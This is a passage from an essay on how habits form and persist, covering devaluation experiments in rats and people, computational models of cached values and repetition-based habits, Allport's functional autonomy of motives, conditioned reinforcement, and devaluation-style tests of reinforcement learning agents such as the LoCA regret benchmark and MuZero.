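The brain may not need a rule for choosing between two systems. An agent can plan part of the way ahead and use a stored value for everything beyond that point, as a chess player looks a few moves ahead and then judges the position. *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction* (Okitsu and Sakai, 2026) models every decision this way. Its agent predicts the results of three actions, just enough to go to the lever, go to the tray and eat. It then adds a stored estimate of how good its situation will be after that. The agent learns this estimate by the same kind of correction as a cached action value, but the estimate belongs to a state rather than an action.

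Okitsu and Sakai trained the simulated agent for between one and 40 half-hour sessions, with a reward available every 30 seconds on average, and then changed the value of eating the food from 1 to −1. The more sessions the agent had trained for, the less its pressing dropped in a five-minute test. This also happened when they switched off all learning after training, so learning during the test was not the cause. They explain that the agent needs only a few sessions to learn what follows each action, but many to learn the long-run value of a situation. The stored part of the estimate therefore keeps growing after the planned part has settled.

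The lever example shows how this could happen if eating returns the agent to the lever instead of ending the trial. The agent plans two actions, pressing and eating, and then adds 0.81 times the stored value of being back at the lever. While the food is good, the planned part is worth 0.9, and the stored value climbs over training towards about 4.7. When the food turns bad, the planned part falls to −0.9. After short training, with a stored value of 1, pressing is worth −0.09. Resting still brings 0.2 and ends the trial, so the agent rests. After long training, pressing is worth about 2.9, so the agent presses. It correctly predicts that the next pellet will be disgusting, but it still values later ones as if they were good.

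Okitsu and Sakai's model is attractive because one mechanism with one set of learning rates also reproduces other results. A signal for a particular food made the simulated agent work harder for that food than for another, as happened with the hungry rats that Eder and Dignath describe. But the agent did this only if it planned at least as far ahead as the food, and Okitsu and Sakai acknowledge that the balance between planned and stored value still depends on how far ahead they set it to plan. They also tuned the penalties for moving and staying put to give plausible rates of pressing. They have tested the model only in simulation, in a much simpler setting than a real cage.

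### Repetition without value

All the explanations so far assume that a habit depends on a stored estimate of reward. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed an older idea that does not. He is known for the law of effect, which states that animals repeat actions that lead to good outcomes, but he also proposed a law of exercise. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* (2025) describes this second law as the tendency of people to repeat what they have done before, whether or not it brought a reward.

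*Habits without values* (2019) turns this into a model in which an action grows stronger simply because the animal has recently taken it. In its simplest form, the rule for the action just taken is:

H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α[1 − H(s,a)]

H is the strength of the habit of taking action a in state s, and α is a learning rate. The strengths of the other actions available in that state shrink towards zero by the same proportion. With α at 0.1, the strength of pressing is 0.41 after five presses in a row, 0.88 after twenty, and 0.995 after fifty. The rule looks like the temporal-difference rule, but it contains no reward or value of the next state.

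A new distaste for the food therefore cannot lower H. Neither can a press that delivers nothing or a disgusting pellet, because every press strengthens the habit whatever follows it. Only doing something else weakens it. This explains why devaluing the food did not significantly suppress pressing in the interval-trained rats of 1983. The model also fits the behaviour of the overtrained mice that kept pressing when each press delayed their drink. In *Computational approaches to habits in a model-free world*, Pauli, Cockburn and colleagues (2018) single out this kind of training as a problem for ordinary model-free learning, which predicts that the disappointing outcomes would quickly reduce the pressing. They add that a falling learning rate could make a model-free learner persist, so the result doesn't rule out cached values.

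An agent that only repeats itself cannot learn to get food, since it would repeat its mistakes as readily as its successes. *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, by Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, therefore pairs a habit system with a goal-directed system that learns about reward. The habit system strengthens whatever action the animal takes, including those the goal-directed system chose, so an action chosen often enough for good reasons becomes a habit. In their simulation, action A was rewarded half the time and action B never was, until the two swapped after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed system soon learned that B was better, but the habit system favoured A long after the change, until the agent had been choosing B consistently.

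People do seem to form habits by repetition. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment, whose plan reviewers had approved in advance, that varied how often people made a response separately from how much reward it earned. Responses that people had made more often became stronger habits, and this kind of habit had little connection with other researchers' value-based measures of habit.

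Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reached a similar conclusion from seven data sets covering 594 people. In most of the experiments, people learned by trial and error which of three keys went with each picture, with two to six pictures in a block. Someone who stores values should become less likely to press a wrong key each time it turns out to be wrong. People avoided their past mistakes when a block had few pictures. In four of the five data sets that included six-picture blocks, they no longer did so in those blocks, and in two of the data sets, people late in learning tended to repeat whichever wrong key they had already pressed more often.

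The model that fitted best combined a fast, forgetful working memory with a slow process that strengthened whichever key the person had pressed, right or wrong. In a separate simulation, the slow process on its own chose at random. When memory guided enough of the choices, the slow process came to prefer the better option, because the agent had chosen it more often. Its preferences then looked like those of an agent that had learned values, which may be why researchers had taken such behaviour as evidence of value learning. Collins does not rule out that value learning contributes in other tasks. The experiments show that people can learn an association without storing a value, but they don't show whether such associations survive devaluation, because none of them devalued a reward after training.

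The repetition account cannot rely on the number of repetitions alone, however, because the reward schedule and the number of foods that rats work for also affect whether long training produces habits. *Habits without values* reports that the model reproduces the effect of schedules. In Miller and colleagues' version, the balance between the habit and goal-directed systems changes with the strength of the habits and with how much reward goal-directed choices bring. The model thus needs a separate rule for choosing between systems, and much of what it predicts about devaluation depends on that rule.

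### A dopamine signal for unexpected movements

If brains learn by repetition, they need some signal that tracks repetition. Many neuroscientists think dopamine, a chemical messenger, carries the reward prediction error. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) found that in one part of the mouse brain it carries an action prediction error instead. Their mice poked their noses into a central port, heard a burst of tones, and then chose a port on the left or right. The correct choice, which earned a reward, depended on whether the tones were mostly low or mostly high.

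The researchers measured dopamine in two parts of the striatum. In the ventral striatum, at the front, dopamine rose when a reward came and dipped when none did. In the tail, at the back, it barely responded to reward and did not change significantly when rewards were larger or smaller than expected. Dopamine in the tail rose when the mouse turned towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain. This rise shrank as the mouse learned the task, even after the researchers allowed for changes in how fast and how sharply the mouse turned. The rise was also smaller when the mouse had made the same choice for the same sound on the previous trial, and it grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound.

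An *action prediction error* should behave this way. It is the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly its situation predicted that action, which is the term 1 − H(s,a) in the repetition rule. It is large when a mouse does something new in a situation and close to zero when the mouse does what it always does there.

A signal can follow repetition without causing learning, so Greenstreet and colleagues also manipulated it. Nine mice that lacked the dopamine neurons supplying the tail of the striatum learned more slowly than five ordinary mice and reached lower accuracy. In other mice, the researchers used light to release dopamine in the tail as the mice made their choices. Over a session, these mice increasingly chose the side paired with stimulation. The stimulation did not bias the choice on the same trial, and it had no effect when delivered at the moment of reward.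 Mice neither sought out nor avoided a place where they received it, so it did not seem to work as a reward.

The tail also became more important with practice. Switching off some of its neurons had no significant effect on the mice's choices early in training, but had a growing effect once they were right more than about 65 per cent of the time. In Greenstreet and colleagues' model, an actor-critic learner first learns which choices are rewarded, and a second system learns to repeat those choices. As rewards stop being surprising, the actor's preferences fade and the repeating system controls the choices. The two systems together learned faster than the actor-critic learner alone, and the repeating system alone learned nothing useful.

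These experiments give the best evidence so far that an animal's brain teaches itself to repeat actions regardless of value. The prediction that actions learned this way survive devaluation comes from the models, though, and nobody in the study spoiled the reward to see whether an expert mouse still turned left. Greenstreet and colleagues cite work on monkeys in which learned responses in the matching region lasted for more than 100 days without reward, but extinction tests measure that kind of persistence, and a devaluation test also changes what the reward is worth.

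Most researchers connect lever-pressing habits with the dorsolateral striatum, just in front of the tail of the striatum. Greenstreet and colleagues recorded responses to reward there, and *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* (2024) reports that dopamine in this region most closely resembled the error in an action value. Greenstreet and colleagues think that movement signals in the dorsolateral striatum may also be action prediction errors. For now, a rat's lever pressing may still depend on a cached value, even if a mouse's turn to the left depends on repetition alone.

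### Actions fused into sequences

Practice also makes actions run together. Pauli and colleagues cite an 1899 study of telegraph operators, which found that the operators could not attend freely to whole sentences until the smaller units had become automatic. A cook turns on the stove and salts the water without deciding to do either. The idea that habits consist of such sequences is most closely associated with Amir Dezfouli and Bernard Balleine. A reviewer's comments published with *Action-sequence learning, habits and automaticity in obsessive-compulsive disorder* draw on their 2019 definition, which includes fast execution, unvarying movement and the "chunking" of separate actions into one.

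On this explanation, a practised rat makes a single decision to press, go to the tray and eat, instead of deciding on each step. Pauli and colleagues describe models in which the animal does not evaluate the actions within a sequence separately, and breaks the sequence up to reconsider it only when it stops leading to the goal. If the food loses its value, nothing within the sequence prompts the rat to stop halfway.

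The rats that Vandaele and colleagues trained with a lever that slid in for each trial fit this picture, since they pressed in quick, regular runs for sugar water and were insensitive to its devaluation. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (2026) offers some support from people. It found that they made fewer errors and responded faster as they learned a sequence, and that the habit's strength depended on how often they had repeated it. The model that best fit their behaviour treated the whole sequence as the habit and strengthened it by repetition alone.

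But fusing actions explains why a rat finishes a sequence better than it explains why the rat starts one. If the rat chooses the whole sequence by planning, it should foresee the disgusting food at the end and not begin. A rat that keeps starting the sequence throughout a test must have some other reason to start, such as a cached value for the sequence or a bare link between the lever and the first movement. Fusion therefore has to be combined with one of the other accounts to explain persistence.

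Reed's results on bursts of responding are also hard to explain on this account. If a burst were a fused sequence that the person had decided to start, devaluation should mainly have made people start fewer bursts, but it had more effect on the responses within each burst. However, a burst of identical presses may not be a fixed sequence in Dezfouli and Balleine's sense, since it has no set length or end.

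### Disabling parts of the brain

All these explanations were built to fit the same behaviour, so they are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone. Brain damage provides a different kind of evidence. Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004), in *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, compared rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum with rats that had surgery without the damage. Both groups then learned to press a lever for sugar on interval schedules, which usually produce habits. Lithium chloride gave some rats in each group an aversion to the sugar.

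The rats with striatal damage adjusted their pressing to the sugar's new value, but the undamaged rats did not. Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2002) had reported in a conference paper, *From habits to actions*, that rats with an intact striatum pressed at similar rates whether or not the outcome had become aversive. Yin and colleagues found in 2004 that both groups cut their consumption of the sugar by similar amounts, so the damage had not simply made the rats more sensitive to illness or more easily put off their food.

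In these experiments the damage came before the training. They show that rats need the dorsolateral striatum to form a habit, but not whether a rat with an established habit still has knowledge that it no longer acts on. Evidence that it does comes from experiments on the infralimbic cortex, a small area on the inner surface of the rat's frontal lobe. *Inactivation of the infralimbic prefrontal cortex reinstates goal-directed responding in overtrained rats* (Coutureau and Killcross, 2003) showed that rats with long training behaved in a goal-directed way again when this area was inactivated. The mice that Manusky and colleagues overtrained likewise became flexible again when the researchers inhibited part of the striatum.

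A rat cannot become sensitive to the value of its food unless it knows which food the lever brings. Switching off a brain area could hardly have taught it that, so the rat must have kept this knowledge while it pressed out of habit. This is evidence against any theory in which the habitual rat has forgotten what it was working for, a possibility that the human experiments of Rafei and colleagues left open for people.

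Daw and colleagues also cite experiments on rats with damage to different parts of the frontal cortex. Each rat had earned about 500 rewards on one lever and about 50 on another. Ordinary rats adjusted to devaluation only on the lever with less training. Rats with damage to the infralimbic cortex adjusted on both levers, while rats with damage to the neighbouring prelimbic cortex adjusted on neither. Daw and colleagues conclude that the two ways of choosing depend on separate parts of the brain and that either can work without the other. They use this to argue against models that blend the two in one process.

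The lesion argument is weaker against Okitsu and Sakai's agent than it may look. Without its stored values, the agent would still plan as far as the food and respond to devaluation. If it instead lost the ability to plan, it would have to rely on its stored values. Okitsu and Sakai did not simulate either kind of damage, so their agent has yet to be compared with the lesion results. The lesions are, however, evidence against a design in which planning and stored values share the same tissue.

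The infralimbic cortex may help animals switch between goal-directed and habitual control rather than store habits. Daw and colleagues mention the suggestion that it helps settle the competition between the two. *The Role Of Infralimbic Cortex In Switching Between An Instrumental Behavior's Status*, a thesis from the University of Vermont, supports a similar idea. The experiment established a single response as goal-directed in one setting and habitual in another. Inactivating the infralimbic cortex turned the goal-directed action into a habit, the reverse of what Coutureau and Killcross found in overtrained rats. Inactivating an area that stores habits should not produce a habit, but inactivating one that helps an animal switch might have either effect, depending on which kind of control the animal was inclined towards at the time.

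Lesion studies don't settle whether a rat with a damaged dorsolateral striatum has lost a cached value or a bare tendency to repeat an action. Lesions separate habitual from goal-directed behaviour fairly cleanly, but brain recordings show signals of model-free and model-based value in largely the same regions, mostly those that goal-directed behaviour depends on. Miller and colleagues infer that both ways of computing value belong to the goal-directed system, and that habit is something else. This would also explain why Gillan and colleagues found no link between model-free learning and insensitivity to devaluation. But, as Miller and colleagues note, several studies have found distinct signals for the two kinds of value, so the inference is suggestive at best.

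### If a habit holds no value

The explanations describe the same behavior but differ on what the rat has stored. If the habit is a cached value, the rat has stored an estimate that was right and is now wrong, and it is reasonable to ask whether that estimate amounts to an end. In Okitsu and Sakai's model, the rat correctly predicts the next pellet, but its value for a situation further ahead is out of date.

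If the habit is a strength that grows with repetition, the rat has stored only how regularly it has pressed in this situation. A strength of 0.995 is not a prediction about food, so spoiling the food cannot make it false. Greenstreet and colleagues remark that such links indirectly store the long-term "value" of an action, since the animal first repeated the action because it was rewarded. Reward does explain how the links formed, but they are not estimates of reward, because the same movements made for any other reason would have produced the same strength.

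A rat of this kind might still hold a stale value. In Greenstreet and colleagues' model, the critic keeps its estimate of expected reward after the actor's preferences have faded, and that estimate could go out of date. But the estimate would no longer make the rat press. The habit would then contain no stale value that could be a final end, and anyone who thinks the rat has come to want pressing for its own sake would have to find that want somewhere else.

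## Functional autonomy: how a means may come to be wanted for itself

Writers on human nature described means turning into ends long before anyone tested for this in rats. In the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism*, John Stuart Mill wrote that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, and that people want it for what it will buy. But they associate it so closely with those things that many come to desire it for itself, and very intensely. Mill thought virtue could become an end in a similar way. People do not naturally aim at it, but those who love it disinterestedly have come to cherish it as part of their happiness rather than as a means to it.

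Mill chose the words "part of their happiness" because he held that people desire nothing but happiness, by which he meant pleasure and the absence of pain. G. E. Moore objected in *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), that Mill had contradicted himself, since anyone who desires money in and for itself desires something other than pleasure. On Mill's account, such a person desires money only as a part of happiness, but it is hard to see how a pile of coins could be part of a pleasure. If Mill meant that the miser enjoys having money, money is still a means, and the miser should be willing to swap it for anything that gave the same enjoyment. If he meant that the miser wants the money itself, the miser has acquired a new final end and Mill's general theory of desire is wrong. Moore's objection damages that theory, but not Mill's observation that misers come to want money for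 itself.

In 1918 the American psychologist Robert Woodworth used a similar observation to explain what makes people act. He distinguished *mechanisms*, which are ways of doing things, from *drives*, which set mechanisms going. A baseball pitcher's aim and timing are mechanisms, while his drives explain why he is pitching at all. Woodworth thought a drive was itself a mechanism, one that is already active and arouses others. A dog's readiness to devour its prey, for example, keeps it searching when it loses the trail. Any mechanism might therefore become a drive. A man may go into business only for the money, but once he has some mastery of the work, its problems begin to interest him and he carries on for their sake.

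### Allport's thesis

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, Gordon Allport (1937) made Woodworth's idea a general principle of adult personality. He argued against psychologists who traced every adult motive to a few inborn ones. For William McDougall, the collector of bric-a-brac, the philanthropist and the mother of a large family all drew their energy from the parental instinct. For psychoanalysts, the source was the sexual instinct. Allport thought these short lists could not account for the variety of things people want. He described adult motives as "self-sustaining, contemporary systems" that grow out of earlier motives but do not depend on them. The tie that remains is "historical, not functional". He compared this to a tree, which grows from a seed but is no longer nourished by it.

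Allport called this *functional autonomy*. He claimed both that an activity can continue after the motive that started it has gone and that what used to be a means is now an end in itself. The first claim doesn't imply the second, because another motive may have replaced the original one, and the person would then still be doing the activity for the sake of something else.

Most of Allport's everyday cases support the weaker claim better than the stronger one. A sailor first goes to sea to earn a living, becomes a wealthy banker, and longs for the sea more than ever. A musician who began practicing seriously because someone sneered at his playing is now too good to be sneered at, and loves his instrument above everything. A miser learned thrift in poverty and grows more miserly with the years, although he is no longer poor. A good workman cannot bring himself to do a careless job, even when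 customers want cheap work and his standards cost him money. In each case the original motive has plausibly gone, but he does not show that nothing has replaced it.

Brown's *The Motivation of Behavior* (1961) offers another explanation of the miser. People learn to feel anxious at signs that they are short of money, and getting money relieves the anxiety. Such a miser still hoards as a means, but now to relieve anxiety instead of to buy bread. One could test this by removing the anxiety, and if the hoarding stopped, it was never autonomous.

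The student who takes a course because it meets at a convenient hour and ends up absorbed in the subject for life raises a different difficulty, because her case may not involve a means becoming an end. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025) reviews evidence that very young children seek out novelty and surprise when they get nothing else from it, and that they want company and like working with adults. If people are born with such tastes, the student may simply have discovered that the subject satisfied one, so that it interested her from the start and the convenient hour only led her to it. Woodworth answered that "curiosity" is only a collective name for many separate interests, each of which appears when a person becomes able to follow the thing in question. A small child, for example, shows no curiosity about how things are related until it can perceive the relations.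 This makes the interest in chess or algebra new, but it doesn't show that the interest grew out of the earlier motive for sitting down to learn.

Allport's best case is a mother who never wanted her child. At first she looks after it out of fear of the neighbours and the law, from a habit of doing any job well, or in the hope of support in old age, and through looking after it she comes to love it. Allport then removes the other motives. The child grows up to be a criminal and a burden on her, the neighbours blame her for indulging him, the law no longer obliges her to help, and she has no pride in him, yet she stands by him. The example works like an experiment, removing the possible ends one at a time and checking whether the behaviour survives. But the example is invented, and McDougall would have said that the parental instinct had merely appeared late.

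### Animals that carried on

Allport did not think that a principle of human psychology needed support from animals, but he offered some. He cited Dodgson's 1917 experiments, in which rats that had learned a habit only when hungry often performed it when full. In a 1933 experiment by Gilhousen, rats that had learned a long, difficult path to a goal kept using it for a time after they had also learned a short, easy one. Richter reported in 1922 that a rat whose activity rises and falls with its feeding times keeps the same rhythm when starved.

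In a 1929 study, Olson put collodion, a liquid that dries to a tight film, on rats' ears, and the rats scratched and cleaned their ears to get it off. He did this again four days later, and from then on they made significantly more cleaning movements than untreated rats. A month after the experiment began, their ears showed no irritation under a microscope, but the rats were still cleaning them a great deal.

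All of these results can be explained without a new end. Gilhousen's rats still reached the goal by the long path, so the path was still a means, and a cached value learned on it would keep them there. The fed rats may have been like Balleine and Dickinson's rats, which kept working for food until they had eaten some while full.

Other psychologists tested whether the surroundings in which an animal had been hungry could by themselves arouse something like hunger. Brown describes an experiment by Anderson, published in 1941, in which five rats had long training in a maze for food while hungry and five others had none. Anderson then fed all ten until they seemed full and ran them through a second maze that contained no food. The trained rats did better, and Anderson concluded that the second maze, which resembled the first, had aroused a learned drive. Siegel tried to confirm this two years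 later with a different maze and could not. Brown also offers more mundane explanations for Anderson's result. The trained rats had more practice at running mazes, and they were more used to handling, so they may have been calmer. They may also still have been hungry, because they had spent many more days on short rations and it is hard to feed a rat until it has no hunger left.

Myers and Miller ran a better-controlled test in 1954. Three groups of hungry rats ran from a white compartment to a black one for food 10, 30 or 70 times, and a control group had no such runs. They then fed all the rats thoroughly and put them in the white compartment, where pressing a small lever opened the door. If the white walls had come to make the rats hungry, getting away from them should have been a relief, and the rats with the most training should have learned fastest. All four groups learned about equally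 well. Myers and Miller suspected that the rats just wanted to explore. Brown reviewed the whole literature and found no convincing evidence that animals can learn to feel hungry in response to a place or a signal.

Even a positive result would have been awkward for Allport. A rat that runs because the maze makes it hungry is still driven by the old motive, which the maze has aroused again, and his critics said the same happened in people. One of them, the behaviourist Edwin Holt, thought that an angler might feel like fishing whenever the weather resembled that of past fishing trips. Allport accepted that this could happen but thought it trivial, because it made people's interests depend on whatever stimulus happened to occur.

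### McDougall's objection and what Allport gave up

McDougall objected to Woodworth's claim that mechanisms can turn into drives. If they could, he argued, a skill should gain driving force as practice perfects it. But walking, talking and dressing are among people's most practised skills, and they supply no driving force of their own, since people walk, for example, to get somewhere.

In *Can Sociology and Social Psychology Dispense with Instincts?* (1924), McDougall explained why. He called motor habits "mere inert machinery" that inborn impulses have to set in motion. John Dewey had written that all habits are demands for certain kinds of activity. McDougall replied that Dewey had confused motor habits with sentiments, such as love or respect, which have a force of their own only because they contain instincts. McDougall could therefore agree that a miser's passion for money is real and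 powerful, and still deny that thrift had become a motive merely through practice.

Allport changed the principle in response to the objection. He now said that a talent has driving power only until it is perfected, and a habit only until it becomes automatic. A child learning to speak talks for the sake of talking. A learner driver is eager to master the car, but once she can drive, she drives only to get somewhere. Allport supported this with experiments in which people remembered interrupted tasks better than finished ones, and went back to them even against opposition. He concluded that a motive is a striving for completion that subsides when the person reaches the goal, and that art, science, religion and love last a lifetime because nobody ever completes them.

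Woodworth had already said much of this. In 1918 he limited his claim to mechanisms that work fairly well but are not yet fully automatic, and he added that the businessman's interest would last only if the work did not become routine. Allport allowed a few exceptions, such as people who like walks or who talk for the sake of talking.

The correction fits the craftsman and the scientist well, but it does not fit several of Allport's own examples. The banker who longs for the sea has no unfinished seamanship to perfect, and the city-dweller who yearns for his native hills is not practising a skill. The correction fits the animal examples even less well, because a habit that a rat has learned thoroughly and performs on a full stomach is already complete. So is a factory worker's faster pace that continues after the bonus for it ends, which Allport also counts as evidence.

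An overtrained lever press is therefore a poor example of an autonomous motive by Allport's own standard. After weeks of training, the rat presses quickly and regularly and has nothing left to master. If Allport is right about finished skills, the pressing should then serve some other motive. He also expects an activity to have its own drive while the animal is still learning it, but rats usually become insensitive to devaluation only later, when on his account the drive should have gone.

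McDougall's view explains the rat's behavior more easily. A rat that has learned to dislike one food through illness is usually still hungry, so hunger in general could keep driving the old habit even though the rat would refuse the food it used to earn. This would not explain a rat that persists after a large meal.

### Habits that are only slow to die

A simpler reading of the animal evidence is that the habits were dying out and the experimenters stopped watching too soon. Allport accepted that an ordinary conditioned reflex fades if nothing renews it, as when a dog stops salivating to a bell that no longer comes with food. In most of his animal cases, the habit is reported as lasting for a limited time. Gilhousen's rats kept to the long path "for a time", and a mollusc that burrows with the tide kept its rhythm for several days in a laboratory without tides. Allport remarks that Olson's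 experiment did not establish whether the rats' cleaning was permanent.

A cached value can easily last a month if the learning rate is low, so persistence for that long is compatible with both slow unlearning and autonomy. The change in behavior over time could distinguish them, because a fading estimate should produce less and less of the activity, whereas Allport says that the sailor's longing and the miser's greed grow as the original reason recedes. None of his animal evidence shows growth, so that part of the thesis rests on anecdote.

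Phobias are harder to explain as slow unlearning, because some last a lifetime after a single fright. But someone who avoids locomotives for forty years never has the uneventful encounters that would correct the fear, just as the agent that gave up pressing after bad food never corrected its value for pressing. This explanation fits Allport's advice that drivers and pilots who have had an accident drive or fly again immediately, before the fear sets.

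The miser may be in a similar position. If he never spends his money, he never discovers that it would now buy little that he wants. Each day of owning it leads only to another day of owning it, so each new estimate of the money's value comes mostly from the previous one, as it did for the agent that returned to the lever after every unrewarded press. Such an estimate would shrink very slowly, but it would still shrink, whereas Allport's miser becomes more miserly.

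A habit that fades is also not necessarily erased. Rigoli notes that a conditioned response that has died out in one place often returns in another, or in the same place after time has passed. An observer who saw an old habit come back might easily mistake it for an independent motive.

### Repetition and interest

Allport's examples mix two kinds of behaviour. Some are fixed acts that continue regardless of what they achieve, as when a baby repeatedly throws its spoon on the floor, a rat cleans a healthy ear, or a man has a tic he would be glad to lose. Others, such as those of the scientist and the musician, involve interests, which can find new outlets. Allport cites experiments in which people with strong aesthetic interests responded faster to words connected with art than to other words, noticed and remembered more about art in a newspaper, cared more about clothes, and put aesthetic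 qualities high when they rated other people's virtues.

A cached action value belongs with the tic and the ear-cleaning. It can keep a rat pressing this lever in this box, but if the lever is bolted down, it gives the rat no reason to look for another way to operate it. A musician who lost a piano could still pursue an interest in music by taking up the violin or going to concerts. Allport wrote that a well-established interest selects and directs any behaviour that bears on it, and a value stored for a single action cannot do that.

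Conditioned reinforcement is a partial example of functional autonomy, because an animal can learn something new to obtain a thing that was once only a sign of food.

### Working for a signal

The glossary of *The amygdala* describes the standard test of conditioned reinforcement. An animal first hears a tone that comes with food. The experimenters then give it two new levers. One sounds the tone but delivers no food, and the other does nothing. If the animal learns to press the lever that sounds the tone, the tone has become a conditioned reinforcer.

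Rats do learn this, but the result is ambiguous, since a rat may press for the tone because it hopes food will follow. Rigoli describes an experiment by Parkinson and colleagues, published in 2005, that addressed this ambiguity. They paired a cue with sugar solution, then used lithium chloride to give the rats an aversion to the sugar before letting them press a lever that produced the cue. The rats still pressed the lever, which they should not have done if they wanted the cue only as a route to sugar. Rigoli adds that Burke and colleagues later found further support for the result.

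This is better evidence for Allport than anything he cited himself. In an ordinary devaluation test, the rat repeats an old action, and repetition alone might explain why the action persists. Here the rat learned a new action after the sugar had been devalued, so an association that grows only with repetition cannot explain it. The rat must have attached some value to the cue. However, if it had not thoroughly learned to dislike the sugar, it might still have been hoping for some.

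Rigoli concludes that the cue had become an end rather than merely a means. He defines an end as any outcome with a nonzero value in the agent's *reward function*, which lists what each outcome is worth to the agent. He thinks the cue first acquires a cached value by being paired with food, and that this value then enters the reward function. He anticipates the objection that cached values do not belong there by definition, and replies that this is too strict, because anyone who accepts that an animal can learn new ends must accept that they enter the reward function somehow.

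But the cached value can lead the agent to a new action without entering the list. Suppose the agent in the lever example values a tone at 0.9 because food has always followed it. The food then turns bad, but the agent learns this when the tone is absent, so the tone keeps its value. The agent now finds a new lever that only sounds the tone. With the same discount factor (0.9) and learning rate (0.1) as before, the first press raises the new lever's value from 0 to 0.081, although no reward has arrived. After four presses its value is 0.236, and the agent prefers pressing to resting, which is worth 0.2. The tone loses a tenth of its value each time it sounds and no food comes. The new lever's value peaks at about 0.31 after nine or ten presses and then falls, and after the twenty-second press the agent goes back to resting.

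This agent works for the tone even when it has no use for the food, as Parkinson's rats did, although the tone never has any reward of its own. The tone's value is left over from an earlier prediction of reward, which the agent corrects through further learning. Real animals are similar in this respect, since Rigoli reports that conditioned reinforcers gradually lose their power when animals keep meeting them without the original reward. If the rat valued the cue for itself, the absence of food should not reduce that value. A defender of Rigoli's view could reply that people also tire of things they want for their own sake, and whether fading disqualifies an end depends on what a final end is.

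A further experiment suggests that the more steps separate a cue from a reward, the less the cue's value depends on that reward. Rigoli describes work by Rescorla in which animals learned that a visual cue meant food, and then, with no food present, that a tone meant the visual cue. When the food lost its value, the animals stopped reacting to the visual cue but still reacted to the tone. Rigoli infers that the visual cue was valuable partly as a route to food, while the tone had become valuable entirely in its own right. However, the experiment measured conditioned responses, which are reactions to a signal, and nobody has yet tested whether animals would work to hear such a tone after devaluation. The animals may have learned to react to the tone without wanting it.

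Burke and colleagues studied rats with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. They found that this region matters when rats want a cue because of the reward it predicts, but not when they want the cue regardless of the reward. This is some evidence that cues have two kinds of value. Rigoli does not know of any comparable study of the other regions involved. No one has established whether longer training makes conditioned reinforcement more resistant to devaluation, as it often does for lever pressing.

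Money is the standard human example. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner proposed that a signal becomes especially valuable when it has come with many kinds of reward, as money has with food, drink and shelter. Experiments have given this modest support at best. Rigoli suggests instead that a signal's value depends on the number of settings in which it predicts reward, so money should mean more to someone who spends it in several towns than to someone who uses a single market. Either proposal would help to explain why misers hoard money rather than, say, bread tickets, and why the desire is so hard to unlearn, since a signal that has led to many rewards in many places must fail to bring reward many times before it loses its value.

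Mill's other example, virtue, is harder to explain because it is not a simple stimulus like a light or a tone. Rigoli sketches a possible explanation. A child whose family approves when she attends religious services, wears traditional clothes and defers to her parents may come to value each of these. Her brain may then generalise to something they share, such as respect for tradition, and she may pursue that even where nobody has ever rewarded her for it. Respect for tradition would then be closer to one of Allport's interests than to a tic, because it could guide actions she has never tried. Rigoli calls this explanation speculative, and no experiment has tested it.

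## Devaluation tests in artificial agents

A researcher who devalues a rat's food has to infer from its lever pressing whether the rat was planning. With an artificial agent, the researcher already knows its design, can set a reward to any number, and can switch off learning during the test. Researchers instead use the test to check whether an agent that its designers call a planner behaves like one. Several well-known agents failed, although they had learned a model of the world and used it to choose actions.

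### A reward that changes in one place

In *The LoCA Regret*, van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) adapted the animal test for programs, calling their version Local Change Adaptation (LoCA). The agent moves around a space with two exits, T1 and T2, at opposite ends. Leaving by T1 gives a reward of 4, leaving by T2 gives 2, and there are no other rewards. In the simplest version, a grid of 25 by 4 squares, each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 3 per cent. The agent therefore does better by heading for T1 unless T1 is more than 22 steps farther away than T2, so T1 is the best choice from almost every square.

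Once the agent has learned this, the researchers cut the reward at T1 to 1 and start every trial inside a small zone around T1, which the agent can leave only by finishing the trial. The agent learns that T1 now gives a reward of 1, but it never gets this lower reward after walking there from a distance. The zone serves the same purpose as the home cage in which a rat eats the pellets that make it ill. The researchers then start the agent midway between the exits. A planner should go to T2 on the first attempt, and an agent with cached values should go to T1.

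To score an agent, van Seijen and colleagues paused its learning at regular intervals and recorded the fraction of test trials that ended at T2. They multiplied each shortfall from 1 by the number of training steps between tests and called the sum the LoCA regret. An agent that failed every test for 5,000 steps and passed every test afterwards would have a regret of 5,000. Unlike an extinction test on a rat, the score measures how long an old preference takes to wear off, because the agent keeps learning from reward between tests.

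The table gives regrets in thousands of steps. The first column of figures is for agents that learned the changed task from scratch. The second is for agents that learned the original task before encountering the new reward near T1.

| Agent | From nothing | After the local change |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 68.3 | 39.5 |
| Sarsa(λ), a model-free method that passes reward back along the whole path | 30.1 | 14.9 |
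| Planner that recalculates all its values at every step | 7.3 | 0 |
| The same planner, learning its model a tenth as fast | 78.8 | 0 |
| The same model, with only the current state's value updated | 10.3 | 1.7 |
| Planner whose model predicts five steps ahead | 34.5 | 34.8 |

The slow planner took longer than Q-learning to learn the task from scratch, but it adapted to the local change immediately. How quickly an agent learns a task therefore doesn't show whether it can plan. The agent in the last row had a model but did no better than an untrained agent. Its model recorded what usually happened five steps after each action, which depended on what the agent usually did next, so the model incorporated the agent's old preference for T1.

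### Planners that failed

Van Seijen and colleagues also tested MuZero, a program that plans with a learned model and had achieved the best results of its time on Atari video games. In their task, a simulated car has to build up speed to climb a hill. With its best settings, MuZero adapted faster than the model-free agent Sarsa(λ), with a regret of about 2,200 steps against 7,300, but a good planner would have had zero regret. A second program, PlaNet, could not learn the task and so received no score.

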